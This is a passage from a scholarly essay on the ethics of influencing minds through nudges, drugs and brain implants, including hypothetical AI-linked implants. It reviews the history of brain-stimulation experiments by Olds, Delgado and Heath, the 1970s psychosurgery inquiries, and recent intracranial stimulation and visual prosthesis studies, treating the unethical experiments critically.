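The remaining difference is that only the paint works through perception. This doesn't seem to make its influence easier to monitor, because the prisoners can see the spray as well as the walls, and the rest of the process is hidden from them in both cases. Nor does it seem to make the influence easier to resist, since nobody can look at a green wall in good light and decide not to see green. A prisoner could avoid the paint's influence by keeping their eyes shut all day, but they could also avoid the spray's by wearing a gas mask, and Douglas stipulates that the two are equally burdensome. People still tend to feel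 that the spray is worse.

This leaves three options, all of which Douglas considers awkward. One can accept that the spray's effect on the mind is as innocent as the paint's. One can decide that the paint is as bad as the spray, which would make many nudges suspect. Or one can insist on a moral difference even though nobody can explain it.

Much of the puzzle's force depends on Douglas's stipulation that prisoners can see the spray, know what it does and can avoid it as easily as they can avoid the paint. The pulses from an implant are invisible, and an AI could change them from one second to the next. The puzzle is therefore no answer to objections about secrecy or the lack of an escape, but those objections apply equally to a website that hides how it influences its visitors.

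### Defences of nudging that would also clear a spray

Douglas has since made the same point against people who defend nudges. A popular defence is that nudging only replaces one influence with another of the same sort. A canteen, for example, has to put its food somewhere, and any arrangement will favour some dishes, whether or not the salad is at eye level. *The Mere Substitution Defence of Nudging Works for Neurointerventions Too* (Douglas, 2022) describes a canteen that sprays a safe drug into the air, giving customers a mild desire for flavours that vegetables tend to have. Their appetites already depended on the chemistry of their brains and surroundings, so the spray only replaces one set of chemical influences with another. If the defence justifies putting the salad at eye level, it seems to justify the spray as well.

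Levy has a different defence, that nudges do give reasons. Food at eye level works as an implicit recommendation, which people respond to with the same mechanisms they use for other recommendations. Ivanković reports Douglas's answer that a spray could carry the same implicit message and make the reasons for eating vegetables just as salient, and sees no obvious way for Levy to respond. The display may be easier to discount than the spray, because a customer who distrusts the canteen can recognise the display as somebody's advice, whereas a sudden craving for broccoli doesn't look like advice from anyone. But plenty of customers don't recognise the display as advice either.

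Douglas considers spraying canteens intuitively wrong, and the argument is a challenge to anyone who accepts the nudge but rejects the spray.

### Several weak differences may add up

Ivanković addresses the challenge with four pairs of cases. In one, a doctor wears a white coat to win patients' trust, while a colleague sprays the examination room with oxytocin, a hormone that increases trust within social groups. In another, one city plants parks to reduce suicide and violent crime, while a second city adds lithium to the water supply for the same purpose. The influences in each pair are equally strong and have no side effects. Ivanković's Similarity Thesis holds that such influences are morally alike. Unlike parity, it leaves open whether the nature of an intervention matters, and holds only that the paired interventions do not differ in nature in a morally relevant way.

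Ivanković looks for differences that withstand scrutiny and would count against the thesis. The spray and the lithium enter the body, which matters somewhat, but less than one might expect. A vanilla scent that made patients more trusting would also enter the body, yet it would hardly seem worse than a white coat that had the same effect.

Disclosure may also help people resist a nudge more than it helps them resist a drug. A patient who knows why doctors wear white coats may be able to stop the coat from influencing them at all. A patient who knows about the oxytocin still has to breathe, and can resist only after the drug has begun to act. Ivanković imagines a university that promises to encourage healthy eating and leaves the details in an optional booklet. Students who object to the salad display can read the booklet and resist the display's influence, but reading about a spray would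 not keep them from inhaling it. The public can also spot a nudge by looking, whereas detecting a drug in the air takes equipment.

The evidence on disclosure is mixed. In one study Ivanković cites, the wording of a medical choice no longer had its usual effect on patients who filled in a simple questionnaire. In another, people who learned that a default was steering their choices about end-of-life care still went along with it, although they may have agreed with the default.

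The remaining difference for Ivanković is whether an activity requires the influence. Nobody can run a canteen without arranging the food or see patients without wearing something, and any choice they make will influence people, whereas a canteen can be run without adding drugs to the air. Some chemical influences are unavoidable too. Someone who designs a building has to choose a ventilation system, which affects how much oxygen the occupants get and how well they concentrate. But nobody minds that sort of chemical influence, which suggests to Ivanković that the distinction is real.

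Ivanković thinks that none of these considerations is enough alone, but that together they make the spray noticeably worse than the display and the oxytocin worse than the white coat. Ivanković calls this the cluster view and admits that it may justify people's instant dislike of the spray without explaining it, since that dislike probably does not come from adding up several subtle considerations. The view is also weaker for some pairs, because people who live among the parks can hardly avoid them.

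All three objections would often apply to a coupled AI. An implant is inside the body, and knowing about a pulse does not stop it. Stimulation is also optional, whereas an AI that answers a question has to choose some words. This last objection weakens once someone relies on a stimulator for treatment, because the controller must then have some setting.

### A right against mental interference

Douglas argues in *Protecting Minds* (2026) that such influences are wrong, however they reach the mind, because everyone has a right against interference with their mind, much like the familiar right against interference with their body.

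The first of its two arguments had already appeared in *An intuitive, abductive argument for a right against mental interference* (Douglas, 2024). The argument is abductive, meaning that it infers the right as the best explanation of what people judge to be wrong in particular cases. *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity* (Douglas and Forsberg, 2021) gives a pair of such cases. In one, a barista thinks that a regular customer looks a little down and slips a mild antidepressant into his coffee, which lifts his mood for a few hours. In the other, a barista slips a mild asthma drug into the coffee of a customer who looks wheezy. Both baristas drug a customer without asking, but giving the antidepressant seems more seriously wrong, or wrong in a different way. A duty not to interfere with minds would explain why.

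The second argument starts from self-ownership. If people own themselves, they own their minds, and owning something brings a right against others interfering with it. This is tidier than the argument from cases, but anyone who thinks ownership is the wrong way to describe a person's relation to themselves can reject its first premise. The weakness of the argument from cases is that it depends on intuitions like people's reactions to the prison puzzle, which Douglas found hard to justify.

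Persuasion also changes minds, often without consent, so the right against mental interference needs limits. Douglas's test counts a significant change to someone's mental states as interference if the process that causes it doesn't respond to the reasons for or against the change. One way to apply the test is to ask what would happen if those reasons were different. If vegetables turned out to be poisonous, an honest argument for eating them would fail, but the canteen's drug would still produce the same desire.

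How significant a mental change is depends on how important the affected mental state is. In a post about his book *Protecting Minds*, Douglas (2026) suggests that a state can be important because many others depend on it, as a scientist's other beliefs depend on trust in the scientific method. It can also be important because the person identifies with it, as someone might with their attachment to a friend who died long ago. Douglas is unsure whether to count later effects. If someone is secretly given a mood-boosting drug and develops a passion for model trains as a result, it isn't clear whether that passion adds to the wrong of drugging them.

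The clearest violations of the right are neurointerventions without consent. But the test doesn't depend on whether a method uses electrodes or chemicals, so a purely psychological method can fail it too. According to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *New open access book 'Protecting Minds'* (2026), examples include subliminal images and the loot boxes in computer games. The debate has long focused mainly on manipulation, coercion and persuasion, and Douglas wants to add mental interference as a separate category.

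The test seems to treat the paint and the spray in the prison examples alike, since both calm prisoners whether or not they have any reason to be calm. Douglas says that the right covers only some influences of this kind, so the paint could still fall outside it. Still, the account gives up the idea that the moral boundary lies between acting directly on the brain and influencing it from outside.

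### Four test cases

How much these disagreements matter for a brain link depends on the case. Douglas has written about loot boxes and secretly lifting someone's mood. For other cases, we have to work out what each author's criterion implies.

A phosphene is a spot of light that someone sees when the visual system is stimulated without light entering the eye. Suppose an implant uses phosphenes to spell out a sound argument for switching pensions.

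This is both a neurointervention and persuasion. On the parity principle, it is no worse than a text message with the same words, apart from the risks of the hardware. It is direct by Bublitz's definition because it bypasses the outward senses. But his reason for caring about directness hardly applies, because the wearer has to read the sentences and can reject them. Closing their eyes doesn't block the letters, so they lose control over whether they see the argument, but they can still judge it for themselves. The argument is active in Focquaert and Schermer's sense, and it gives the kind of reasons Shaw asks for.

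Under Douglas's test, the lights would interfere with the wearer's vision without consent if the effect were significant enough, because they appear whether or not there is anything to see. The new belief about pensions does not count as interference, because it depends on the quality of the argument. Ivanković could add that the sender did not need to use the implant when an email would have done, which makes the sender a nuisance even if the argument is good.

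A loot box is a container in a computer game whose contents the player finds out only by opening it. Because good prizes turn up unpredictably, opening boxes can condition players to want to open more, and it does so only through what they see and hear.

The verdicts nearly reverse for loot boxes. Bublitz and Merkel count the conditioning as indirect, so players should have more control over it than over an electrode. But they do not excuse everything that comes through the senses, and they object to subliminal images in online shops. The active/passive scale gives an unclear answer, because the player presses the buttons but does not work at acquiring the urge. Shaw's test counts more clearly against loot boxes, because a well-timed prize is no reason to play for another hour. For the same reason, Douglas thinks they probably infringe the right against mental interference, as the Uehiro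 Oxford Institute's *New Book* explains. On the cluster view, a loot box is less bad than a drug with the same effect, because it does not enter the body and a player who understands the trick may be able to resist it. But it can't be excused as necessary, since a game can do without one.

The views disagree most clearly about these two cases. Someone who judges influence by its route into the brain will object more to the phosphenes, while someone who judges it by whether it works through reasons will object more to the loot box. A supporter of parity cannot rank them without knowing how the pension and the extra hours of play turned out. The phosphene case seems to be strong evidence that the route isn't all that matters, since it is hard to feel that anyone is much wronged by receiving a good argument as dots. And if the loot box really is mental interference, an AI can interfere in this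 way without a brain link. Decoded neurofeedback, which rewards people for producing brain patterns without telling them what the patterns stand for, would combine this kind of conditioning with brain reading.

An implant could raise someone's mood for ten minutes while a salesperson gives them an honest pitch for a loan. Shops already try something similar with music and free chocolate.

The parity principle implies that the implant and the chocolate are equally bad if they lead to equally bad loans. Everyone else in the debate has some reason to treat the implant as worse. It is direct, passive and easy to miss, and the seller could leave it out, unlike the background sound in a shop. But for Shaw and Douglas, a milder form of the same complaint applies to the chocolate, because neither the chocolate nor the implant's current gives the customer a reason to feel more cheerful about borrowing.

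It is hard to judge how serious the wrong is. Ten minutes of good cheer is a slight change, but the loan may last for years. The question Douglas leaves open about model trains, whether later effects count, is therefore central here. If they do not count, each of a series of tiny, well-timed lifts in mood might be too small to matter, however much the series costs the customer in total.

Emotions also carry information, so removing one can distort a choice even if everything the salesperson says is true. In *Neural Implants and the TRICK to Autonomy*, Kiener and Douglas imagine a man with bipolar disorder whose AI-run implant evens out his emotions. He is offered a stressful job far from his family and therapist. Each time he starts to feel anxious about it, the implant calms him, and he accepts the job, which damages his health, although nobody meant to influence his decision. They also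 describe a student whose implant makes him feel tired whenever he needs rest to prevent a seizure. The urge is hard to resist, but Kiener and Douglas think it can increase his autonomy, since seizures would restrict him far more. By that standard, the mood lift is objectionable partly because it serves the seller's aims rather than the customer's.

Suppose someone wonders whether two medicines are safe to take together. An AI works out the correct answer and writes it into their brain, where it feels like their own thought, as if they already knew it. No existing device can do this.

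A supporter of parity would weigh the benefit of a fast, correct answer against the drawback of not knowing where it came from. For Bublitz, much depends on whether the person asked for the service and can switch it off. Focquaert and Schermer would worry that people cannot endorse or reject a change they do not know about. The answer also fails Shaw's test, because the person receives a conclusion without reasons for it, even though the AI had good ones.

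That last detail makes Douglas's test hard to apply. The AI chose its answer because the evidence supported it, so the process is sensitive to reasons if the AI counts as part of it. If only what happens inside the person counts, the process is not sensitive to reasons, since the device would install a false answer just as easily. The second reading seems better, because a superintendent who released the calming spray only when the prisoners had good reason to calm down would still be drugging them.

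Consent would remove the infringement, but it is not clear what the person has to consent to. Kiener and Douglas distinguish type transparency (knowing what a device does in general) from token transparency (knowing about each occasion on which it acts). They give priority to type transparency because constant notifications can make a patient anxious. Token transparency seems to matter more when an AI plants answers in someone's mind. A person who knows that some of their thoughts come from an AI, but not which ones, can't discount the doubtful ones without also doubting their own memory. A faint tone with each answer would let them treat the answer as advice, although they would still have to ask the AI for its reasons.

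## Experiments in controlling behaviour by brain stimulation, 1950s to 1970s

The philosophers stipulate that the calming sprays and mood-lifting implants in their examples work perfectly. From the 1950s to the 1970s, researchers tried to change behaviour with real electrodes, first in animals and then in people. The case for Rafferty's police state rests partly on their results.

### Rats that worked for current

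In the early 1950s the psychologist James Olds put a rat in an open enclosure and pressed a button to send quarter-second bursts of current through an electrode in its brain. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999), he noticed that the rat kept returning to where it had received the last burst. *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reported that current in the septal area, deep in the front of the brain, and in some other regions worked as a reward. When Olds let rats press a lever to stimulate themselves, some did so for 24 hours without rest, as often as 5,000 times an hour, according to Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*.

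Olds trained the first rat to go to a corner just by choosing when to press the button that stimulated its brain. So someone who controls a strong enough reward can steer an animal towards a goal without knowing how its brain represents that goal. The method is slow, and the animal must first happen to do the right thing, but it takes much less neuroscience than writing an intention directly into the brain. It is probably the result from this period that an AI capable of trial and error could use most easily.

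### Delgado's cats and monkeys

José Delgado, a Spanish physiologist who took a post at Yale in 1950, wanted to stimulate animals while they lived normally among others of their kind. He built the stimoceiver, a radio device that sent current into the brain and recorded electrical activity from it, so the animals didn't have to trail wires. *Neurorights in History* (Schleim, 2021) describes it as a precursor of today's brain interfaces.

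Delgado had the most precise control over reflexes. In a New York lecture, *Evolution of Physical Control of the Brain*, Delgado (1965) said he could widen or narrow a monkey's pupil by turning a dial. One monkey's pupil stayed small through three days of continuous stimulation.

Limbs were harder to control. Current applied near the front of a cat's brain raised its left hind leg, barely at 1.2 milliamperes and fully at 1.8. The cat remained friendly, and if it was badly balanced, it spread its forelegs before the hind leg began to bend. When it jumped off a table to reach food, 1.5 milliamperes had no effect, but 2 milliamperes bent the leg in mid-air and the cat landed badly.

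The most elaborate result came from Ludi, the dominant female in a colony of five monkeys. Delgado stimulated her red nucleus, a midbrain structure that helps control movement. Each time, she stopped what she was doing, turned her head to the right, stood up, circled, walked on two feet, climbed a pole and came down. Then she threatened lower-ranking monkeys, approached some of the others peacefully, and resumed what she had been doing. In one experiment, Delgado repeated this kind of stimulation every minute for two weeks, and the sequence stayed the same except when the monkey was falling asleep. The sequence also failed when someone waved a catching net and the colony fled, and it shrank to a short turn or vanished when Ludi was eating after a day without food.

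Delgado discovered Ludi's sequence by putting current into a particular spot in the brain. He did not compose it, and fear or hunger could override it. His statement that his animals performed "as if they were electronic toys under human control" therefore overstates what he found. In *Physical Control of the Mind*, he more carefully describes electricity as a trigger for sequences that the organism already contains, some inherited and others learned.

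He also claimed to have changed a monkey's social rank. For an hour, he stimulated the dominant male's caudate nucleus, a deep brain structure involved in movement and emotion, for five seconds every minute. The monkey's face looked more peaceful, and the others began to move around the cage without their usual deference. Delgado wrote that this fulfilled the old dream of overpowering a dictator by remote control. But the other monkeys may have been reacting to the dominant male's expression, which can change without a matching change in feeling. Marzullo (2017) recounts in *The Missing Manuscript of Dr. Jose Delgado´s Radio Controlled Bulls* that Delgado had seen this in cats. Stimulating one part of the hypothalamus made tame cats look enraged, but they didn't attack, and they behaved submissively when a cagemate attacked them. Stimulating another part produced real attacks.

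### What stopped the bull

Delgado's best-known experiment took place on a ranch in Córdoba, Spain. He stood in the ring holding a cape and a transmitter while a fighting bull named Lucero charged. When Lucero was two or three metres away, Delgado switched on the current and the bull stopped. The New York Times (1965) described it on the front page as probably the most spectacular demonstration of its kind. Some accounts date it to 1963, but the newspaper and Marzullo both give 1964.

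Delgado believed that he had inhibited the bull's aggression. Elliot Valenstein, an American psychologist who also worked on brain stimulation, disagreed. In his 1973 book *Brain Control*, he argued that current in the caudate nucleus had probably interrupted the bull's movements in general. A stronger version of this interpretation is that the current forced the bull to turn away.

Delgado never published a formal paper on the bulls, so for decades there was little evidence to settle whether stimulation had made them less aggressive. Marzullo translated Delgado's fullest account, a chapter he wrote in 1981 for a Spanish encyclopedia of bullfighting. Much of it supports Valenstein. Stimulating the caudate nucleus or the front of the thalamus made bulls stop chewing or walking, which is hard to explain as a loss of aggression. The bull Lucero also charged again as soon as the current stopped,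 and rammed the barrier that Delgado was sheltering behind.

The evidence for forced turning comes mainly from a second bull, Cayetano. At 0.5 milliamperes in the left caudate nucleus, he turned his head to the left. At 0.7 he walked in a full circle, and at 0.9 he circled faster. Current on the right side made him circle to the right. The *New York Times* also reported that a second button made the charging bull turn right and trot away. But Delgado wrote that Lucero stood still while the current was on, so turning may not explain the famous halt.

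Delgado reported that after repeated stimulation, bulls tolerated people in the ring for several minutes without attacking, which fits his view better. The caudate nucleus belongs to emotional as well as motor circuits, so some effect on aggression is possible. But he didn't score the bulls' behaviour or examine their brains afterwards to see where the electrodes had been, and his attempts to make docile bulls aggressive failed. He also reassured bullfighting purists, who worried that cheats would implant electrodes in their bulls, that the effect varied from one bull to the next.

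### Heath's patients and the attempt to change a man's sexuality

The psychiatrist Robert Heath, who founded the department of psychiatry and neurology at Tulane University, began putting electrodes in people's brains in 1950. He did this to dozens of psychiatric patients, according to AANS Neurosurgeon's *In Review*, which is favourable to him. Most came from the back wards of state mental hospitals, and Heath left the electrodes in for days at first and later for years, according to Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality*. He claimed that stimulation could bring on fear, rage, hilarity and sexual pleasure, and relieve schizophrenia. Like Olds and Milner, he was especially interested in the septal area.

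In 1972 Heath reported an attempt to make a gay man heterosexual. The man, whom he called B-19, was 24 and had epilepsy. *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male* (Moan and Heath, 1972) states that B-19 had been in hospital repeatedly for chronic suicidal depression. He was in police custody for possessing marijuana when he agreed to take part.

Heath implanted electrodes in B-19's brain and gave him a button to stimulate it. In one three-hour period, B-19 stimulated his septal area 1,200 times. He reported pleasure, warmth and sexual arousal, and protested whenever the researchers took the device away. They showed him a heterosexual pornographic film, which aroused him. Heath then paid a 21-year-old prostitute to have sex with B-19 in a curtained room, with wires running from his head to recording instruments next door. Heath stimulated B-19's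 septal area during the encounter and declared the experiment a success.

B-19 was in custody and had a history of suicidal depression, so he could hardly have consented freely. The brain surgery and the sex were meant to change his homosexuality, which did not need curing, although American psychiatry still classified it as a disorder. Heath also used a paid woman's body as part of the procedure. Because the experiment had no comparison condition, it could not have shown that stimulation changed anyone's orientation.

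Heath said that B-19 stayed heterosexual and had a ten-month affair with a married woman. *Scientific American* mentions a later review that casts doubt on this. The Tulane Hullabaloo's *Tulane Medical School's controversial history of gay conversion therapy* reports that he had sex with both men and women in the following 11 months. The stimulation seems to have made him feel pleasure and arousal, which Heath then tried to attach to women through the film and the encounter. Nothing in the published results suggests that the current itself created a preference for women.

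Still, B-19's protests suggest that a person who badly wants more stimulation may do a lot for whoever controls the button instead of resisting, even with their beliefs and reasoning intact.

### Stimulation and surgery for violence

In Boston, the neurosurgeon Vernon Mark and the psychiatrist Frank Ervin treated violent patients, many of whom had epilepsy. They suspected that abnormal discharges in the amygdala, a structure deep in the temporal lobe involved in fear and anger, triggered the violence. They placed electrodes there to record activity and stimulate different points. If they found a source of the abnormal discharges, they could destroy the tissue, an operation called amygdalotomy.

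*Violence, mental illness, and the brain* (Faria, 2013) describes a patient, "Julia S.", who had suffered from encephalitis as a small child and had seizures and sudden rages, during which she had stabbed two people. Delgado joined the case and fitted her with a stimoceiver. She is evidently the woman he calls J. P. in his book. In the passage that Schleim quotes, she was singing and playing the guitar when Delgado sent 1.2 milliamperes into her right amygdala by radio. In the seventh second she threw the guitar aside and attacked the wall, then paced around for several minutes until she calmed down. The same thing happened on another day.

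This is the strongest evidence from the period that current could produce a violent emotion in a person on demand. But the patient had a diseased brain and already suffered such rages, so the current set off an attack much like the ones she already had. In another patient, stimulating the amygdala reduced aggression.

Mark and Ervin then destroyed tissue in Julia's amygdala. After two years she had no more attacks of rage, though she still had some impulsive anger. She could live at home and attend classes, but her psychosis continued. The team performed about 20 amygdalotomies, and Faria reports that many patients improved but were not cured. Faria is sympathetic to the surgeons, and the evidence is weak because the doctors selected and followed up their own patients without a comparison group.

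In 1967 the two men and the neurosurgeon William Sweet also suggested, in a letter to the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, that diagnosis and surgery might help to prevent urban riots and other "senseless violence". Their results came from a few people with epilepsy and gave no support for extending the idea to crowds with political grievances.

### Valenstein's case and the difference between behaviour and thought

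Valenstein thought that both the enthusiasts and the frightened public had misread experiments like these. In Schleim's summary, *Brain Control* describes five limits on what stimulation can do. Surgeons can't place an electrode with complete precision, and even a well-placed one may have different effects because brains differ. The response also depends on the person's personality and history, and on the situation at that moment. Learning changes the brain over time, so the same current may have a different effect later.

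Delgado's own results illustrate several of these. Similar stimulation made Cayetano spin round and Lucero stop abruptly, and Ludi's routine disappeared when she was hungry. INHN's *A Distinguished but Controversial Career*, an essay on Delgado's work, also says that the effects were imprecise and that other researchers struggled to reproduce them, and adds that they led to no useful treatments. Schleim, writing almost half a century after *Brain Control*, thinks Valenstein's view has held up better than Delgado's.

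Another of Valenstein's objections to plans for pacifying people was that the brain's organisation makes it impossible to remove aggression without weakening abilities worth keeping. He worried that influential people would still come to treat violence as mainly the product of diseased brains "rather than a diseased society".

These experiments provide much stronger evidence for control of behaviour than for control of thought. Experimenters could reliably change the size of a pupil, bend a limb or interrupt an action. Delgado noted that patients couldn't prevent their hand from bending when he stimulated the motor cortex, although one patient explained away movements that the current had caused. Control over emotion was cruder. Rage and pleasure sometimes followed stimulation, but the current doesn't seem to have determined what those feelings were directed at. Julia attacked the nearest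 wall, and Heath had to supply the film and the woman. Delgado also tried to evoke hallucinations and memories, as the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield had done before him, but that falls far short of choosing what someone will believe or intend.

Rafferty's scenario requires more than Delgado demonstrated. An implant could cause pain or fear, but Delgado's experiments did not show that a device could recognise a hostile thought or suppress one kind of anger while leaving people able to work.

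The limits Valenstein described may constrain an AI linked to a brain less than they constrained a scientist with a hand-held transmitter. Delgado had to find out by trial and error what each electrode did, and he could watch only a few animals. A closed-loop system could run thousands of small trials on one person, learn how that person's responses depend on mood or time of day, and adjust as those responses change. This would help with variation between people and situations, as long as the system could measure the intended result. It would not help much if the electrode affects wanted and unwanted functions at the same time.

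### Public alarm and the inquiries of the 1970s

By the early 1970s, many Americans feared that the government would use brain surgery and electrodes against people it found troublesome. The psychiatrist Peter Breggin warned of a return to lobotomy, an operation on the frontal lobes that American surgeons had performed an estimated 40,000 times. His articles singled out the suggestion about riots. The film *A Clockwork Orange* and Michael Crichton's novel *The Terminal Man*, about a patient with electrodes in his brain, added to the alarm. So did reports that three prisoners in California had undergone psychosurgery (brain surgery intended to change behaviour or emotions).

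*Use of Psychosurgery in Practice and Research* (1977), a Department of Health, Education, and Welfare publication containing a national commission's report, recounts what followed. Senator Sam Ervin questioned federal officials about their support for behaviour modification, and in 1974 the Justice Department's law-enforcement agency stopped funding research that involved psychosurgery. In Michigan, the lawyer Gabe Kaimowitz intervened on behalf of a confined mental patient about to become the first subject in a study of surgery for aggression. The state legislature had funded the study, and both a scientific and a human rights committee had approved it. In July 1973 three judges ruled that a patient held involuntarily could not validly consent to an experiment so dangerous and irreversible.

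Congress considered a two-year moratorium on psychosurgery in federally funded facilities but settled for an investigation, which it assigned to the new commission in 1974. The commission counted implanted electrodes as psychosurgery if their main purpose was to change behaviour or emotions. It also included direct brain stimulation by any other means, and gave ultrasound and lasers as examples. Its definition would therefore cover some of the devices that companies now hope to build. It excluded surgery for movement disorders such as Parkinson's.

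The commission did not recommend banning psychosurgery. It concluded that doctors should use it only to meet the patient's own health needs, which ruled out operating on someone for the sake of public order. It also called for strict controls, with extra safeguards for prisoners, children and people in mental institutions. George Annas, a lawyer and one of the commission's critics, found it surprising that a body set up to protect research subjects would promote such an experimental and controversial procedure.

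Casey (2015), in *The Surgical Elimination of Violence*, notes that several government inquiries rejected the charge that psychosurgery was part of a political project to suppress dissent. But Casey doubts that any inquiry could have ended the dispute. Officials wanted better evidence and stricter procedures, while many critics objected to the very purpose of controlling people's behaviour. Disputes over brain links could be similarly hard to settle, because a careful trial can show that a device is safe but not who should decide what it does.

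### Comparing Cold War mind control with today's interfaces

Secret programmes had mistreated people more severely, though mostly without electrodes. MKUltra, which the CIA ran from 1953 to 1973, sought a truth serum and ways to manipulate behaviour. It relied especially on drugs, but the National Security Archive (2026) lists hypnosis, electroshock, isolation and sleep deprivation among the other methods the agency considered. Heath played a small part, testing a supposed brainwashing drug for the CIA on animals and a prisoner, according to The Independent's *The man who fried gay people's brains*.

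In *Mind Control*, a discussion paper from Harvard's Carr Center, Meier (2025) compares MKUltra's aims with what brain-computer interfaces can do. Meier concludes that the interfaces could in principle achieve some of those aims, and that interest in mind control persists. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Life-changing brain tech, but with a chilling caveat*, the paper describes people who had to listen to looped recordings, even during drugged sleep, and others who received strong electric shocks several times a day for weeks. Some lost important memories or the ability to walk unaided. As far as anyone knows, the programme's researchers never learned how to control people's behaviour.

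Meier worries that better technology could remove that obstacle. One of his examples is a patient with no criminal record who broke into a parked car when his deep brain stimulator was on, and returned to normal when it was off. But Meier accepts that this was a side effect. "We're not at a point where you could create this effect at will," he told the *Gazette*. The case shows that stimulation can change behaviour dramatically, which Julia's doctors already knew. It doesn't show that doctors can choose the change, which is the problem Valenstein discussed.

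The comparison is stronger for motives than for methods. A government that secretly drugged people hoping to control them would presumably have tried a brain implant if it had thought one would work. Meier still supports developing the technology in the United States, partly to stay ahead of rival powers, although he lists renewed rivalry between blocs as one of the conditions that make misuse likely.

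He also thinks that brain interfaces are coming dangerously close to MKUltra's other goal, getting information from unwilling people. The evidence doesn't seem to support that yet, since participants could defeat Tang's fMRI decoder whenever they chose.

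## Sensations, movements and memories produced by stimulation

Unlike Delgado's cats and monkeys, people can describe what stimulation feels like. Before operating on severe epilepsy, surgeons often put electrodes in the patient's brain for several days to find where the seizures start. A doctor then sends current through one pair of electrodes at a time while the patient is awake and describes anything that happens. Much of what scientists know about the experiences a current can produce comes from these tests. The tests also show how often a current produces no experience at all, which matters for the premise that a neural link can reliably change mental states.

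### How often people notice anything at all

*Intrinsic network architecture predicts the effects elicited by intracranial electrical stimulation* (Fox, Baek and colleagues, 2020) pooled ten years of such tests at Stanford, at 1,537 sites on the cortex of 67 patients. After each burst of current, a neurologist asked something like "Did you notice anything?" If the patient hadn't, the neurologist raised the current step by step to the safe limit. Only 573 sites, or 37%, produced a movement or an experience that the patient could report.

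The rate depended heavily on where the electrode was. The study sorted the sites into seven networks, which are groups of brain areas whose activity rises and falls together.

| Network | Main role | Sites tested | Sites with an effect | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somatomotor | Touch and movement | 291 | 159 | 55% |
| Visual | Sight | 182 | 94 | 52% |
| Salience | Picking out what matters at the moment | 210 | 104 | 50% |
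| Dorsal attention | Directing attention | 71 | 28 | 39% |
| Frontoparietal | Planning and control | 169 | 54 | 32% |
| Limbic | Emotion and reward | 195 | 47 | 24% |
| Default | Memory, imagination and thoughts about oneself | 419 | 87 | 21% |

The kind of effect was also easier to predict in sensory and motor areas. In the visual network, 87% of the effects were visual, and in the somatomotor network, 89% were movements or bodily sensations. Stimulating association areas, which combine information from many sources, produced fewer but more varied effects, including emotions and occasionally memories.

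Patients seem to have reported these effects fairly accurately. In 116 trials the neurologist only pretended to switch on the current, and patients reported an effect 11 times. One patient made five of those reports.

On average, the silent sites received more current than it took to get an effect elsewhere in the same network, so weak current doesn't explain them. Fox and colleagues suggest that the arrangement of the neurons matters more. In sensory areas, neighbouring neurons tend to respond to similar things, so a current that hits half a million cells at once can still produce a fairly clear signal, such as a light in the upper left. In association areas, single neurons respond to mixtures of perceptions, actions and intentions. Neighbours there may have little in common, so activating them together probably doesn't produce a pattern resembling any particular thought.

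This is evidence against an AI being able to put a chosen thought into someone's head by stimulating these areas with today's electrodes. It is weaker evidence against an AI being able to make the person's judgement slightly worse. The patients were resting, and Fox and colleagues point out that current at a silent site might still affect performance on a demanding task. Someone who is only asked whether they noticed anything could easily miss such a change.

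### Why spots of light do not add up to a picture

Phosphenes are among the most dependable effects of brain stimulation. The visual cortex forms a map of the visual field, so the position of an electrode largely determines where the person sees the light. In 1968, Brindley and Lewin put electrodes over the right side of a blind woman's visual cortex, and she saw light on the left, according to the review *Modulating Brain Activity with Invasive Brain–Computer Interface*. Stimulation can also keep producing phosphenes over many months. In *Phosphene perceptions and safety of chronic visual cortex stimulation*, Niketeghad and colleagues (2020) studied phosphenes in one blind person over 19 months and 41 sessions, using eight electrode contacts.

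Phosphenes that appear together can interact and merge, so they don't combine like the pixels of a screen. For decades, engineers had hoped to produce simple shapes by stimulating several electrodes in the right places, with each electrode adding one dot. In *Dynamic Stimulation of Visual Cortex Produces Form Vision*, Beauchamp, Oswalt and colleagues (2020) stimulated five electrodes at once in one participant and expected five dots, but the participant saw two large blobs. The current also drives every neuron near the electrode, whatever feature it normally responds to, whereas seeing a letter T activates mainly the neurons tuned to vertical and horizontal lines.

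The team solved this by drawing the letter, stimulating electrodes one after another along its path, instead of displaying it all at once. They compare this to writing on someone's palm. If you press several blunt points into the palm in the shape of a Z, the person feels a vague touch, but if you trace the Z with one finger, they recognise it immediately. To fill the gaps, the researchers divided the current between two neighbouring electrodes, which produced a phosphene between the two usual positions. As they shifted current from one electrode to the other, the phosphene moved across. One blind participant said such a sequence looked "like a line being drawn".

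The experiments involved four sighted people with epilepsy and two blind people, according to Lab Manager. One blind participant, with six electrodes, identified 37 of 40 patterns correctly from four options. The other, with five electrodes, identified 14 of 15 from five options. Neither needed training. A sighted participant with a 24-electrode grid did worse, identifying 15 of 23 from four options, though guessing would have given about six correct answers.

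*Visual percepts evoked with an intracortical 96-channel microelectrode array* (Fernández, Alfaro and colleagues, 2021) describes a 57-year-old woman, completely blind for 16 years, who had 96 tiny electrodes inserted into her visual cortex for six months. Of these, 88 produced phosphenes, with an average current of 67 microamperes. Beauchamp's electrodes, which lay on the surface of the brain, needed up to several milliamperes.

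Smaller currents spread less, but merging remained a problem. When the researchers stimulated two electrodes at once, the woman saw a single phosphene 76% of the time. If they waited more than a quarter of a second between the two, she saw separate phosphenes at least 90% of the time. Even so, they produced letters by stimulating up to 16 electrodes simultaneously, not by tracing. She recognised i, L, C, V and O, and could tell pairs apart more than 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With practice she learned to distinguish a big O from a small one without mistakes.

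But many patterns didn't look like letters to her, and some looked like the wrong letter. In one case, two separate groups of electrodes unexpectedly produced an L. So the researchers had to find out by trial and error which patterns she could read.

Her first weeks with the implant are also relevant to whether people can tell what a device is doing to them. Like many blind people, she already saw spontaneous flashes, and at first she couldn't tell them from the ones the electrodes caused. She needed two months of almost daily sessions to learn to tell them apart reliably. It helped that the device's phosphenes always appeared in the same region and that a tone sounded whenever stimulation began. After training, she detected 947 of 1,000 real stimulations and reported a phosphene in only 23 of 500 fake ones.

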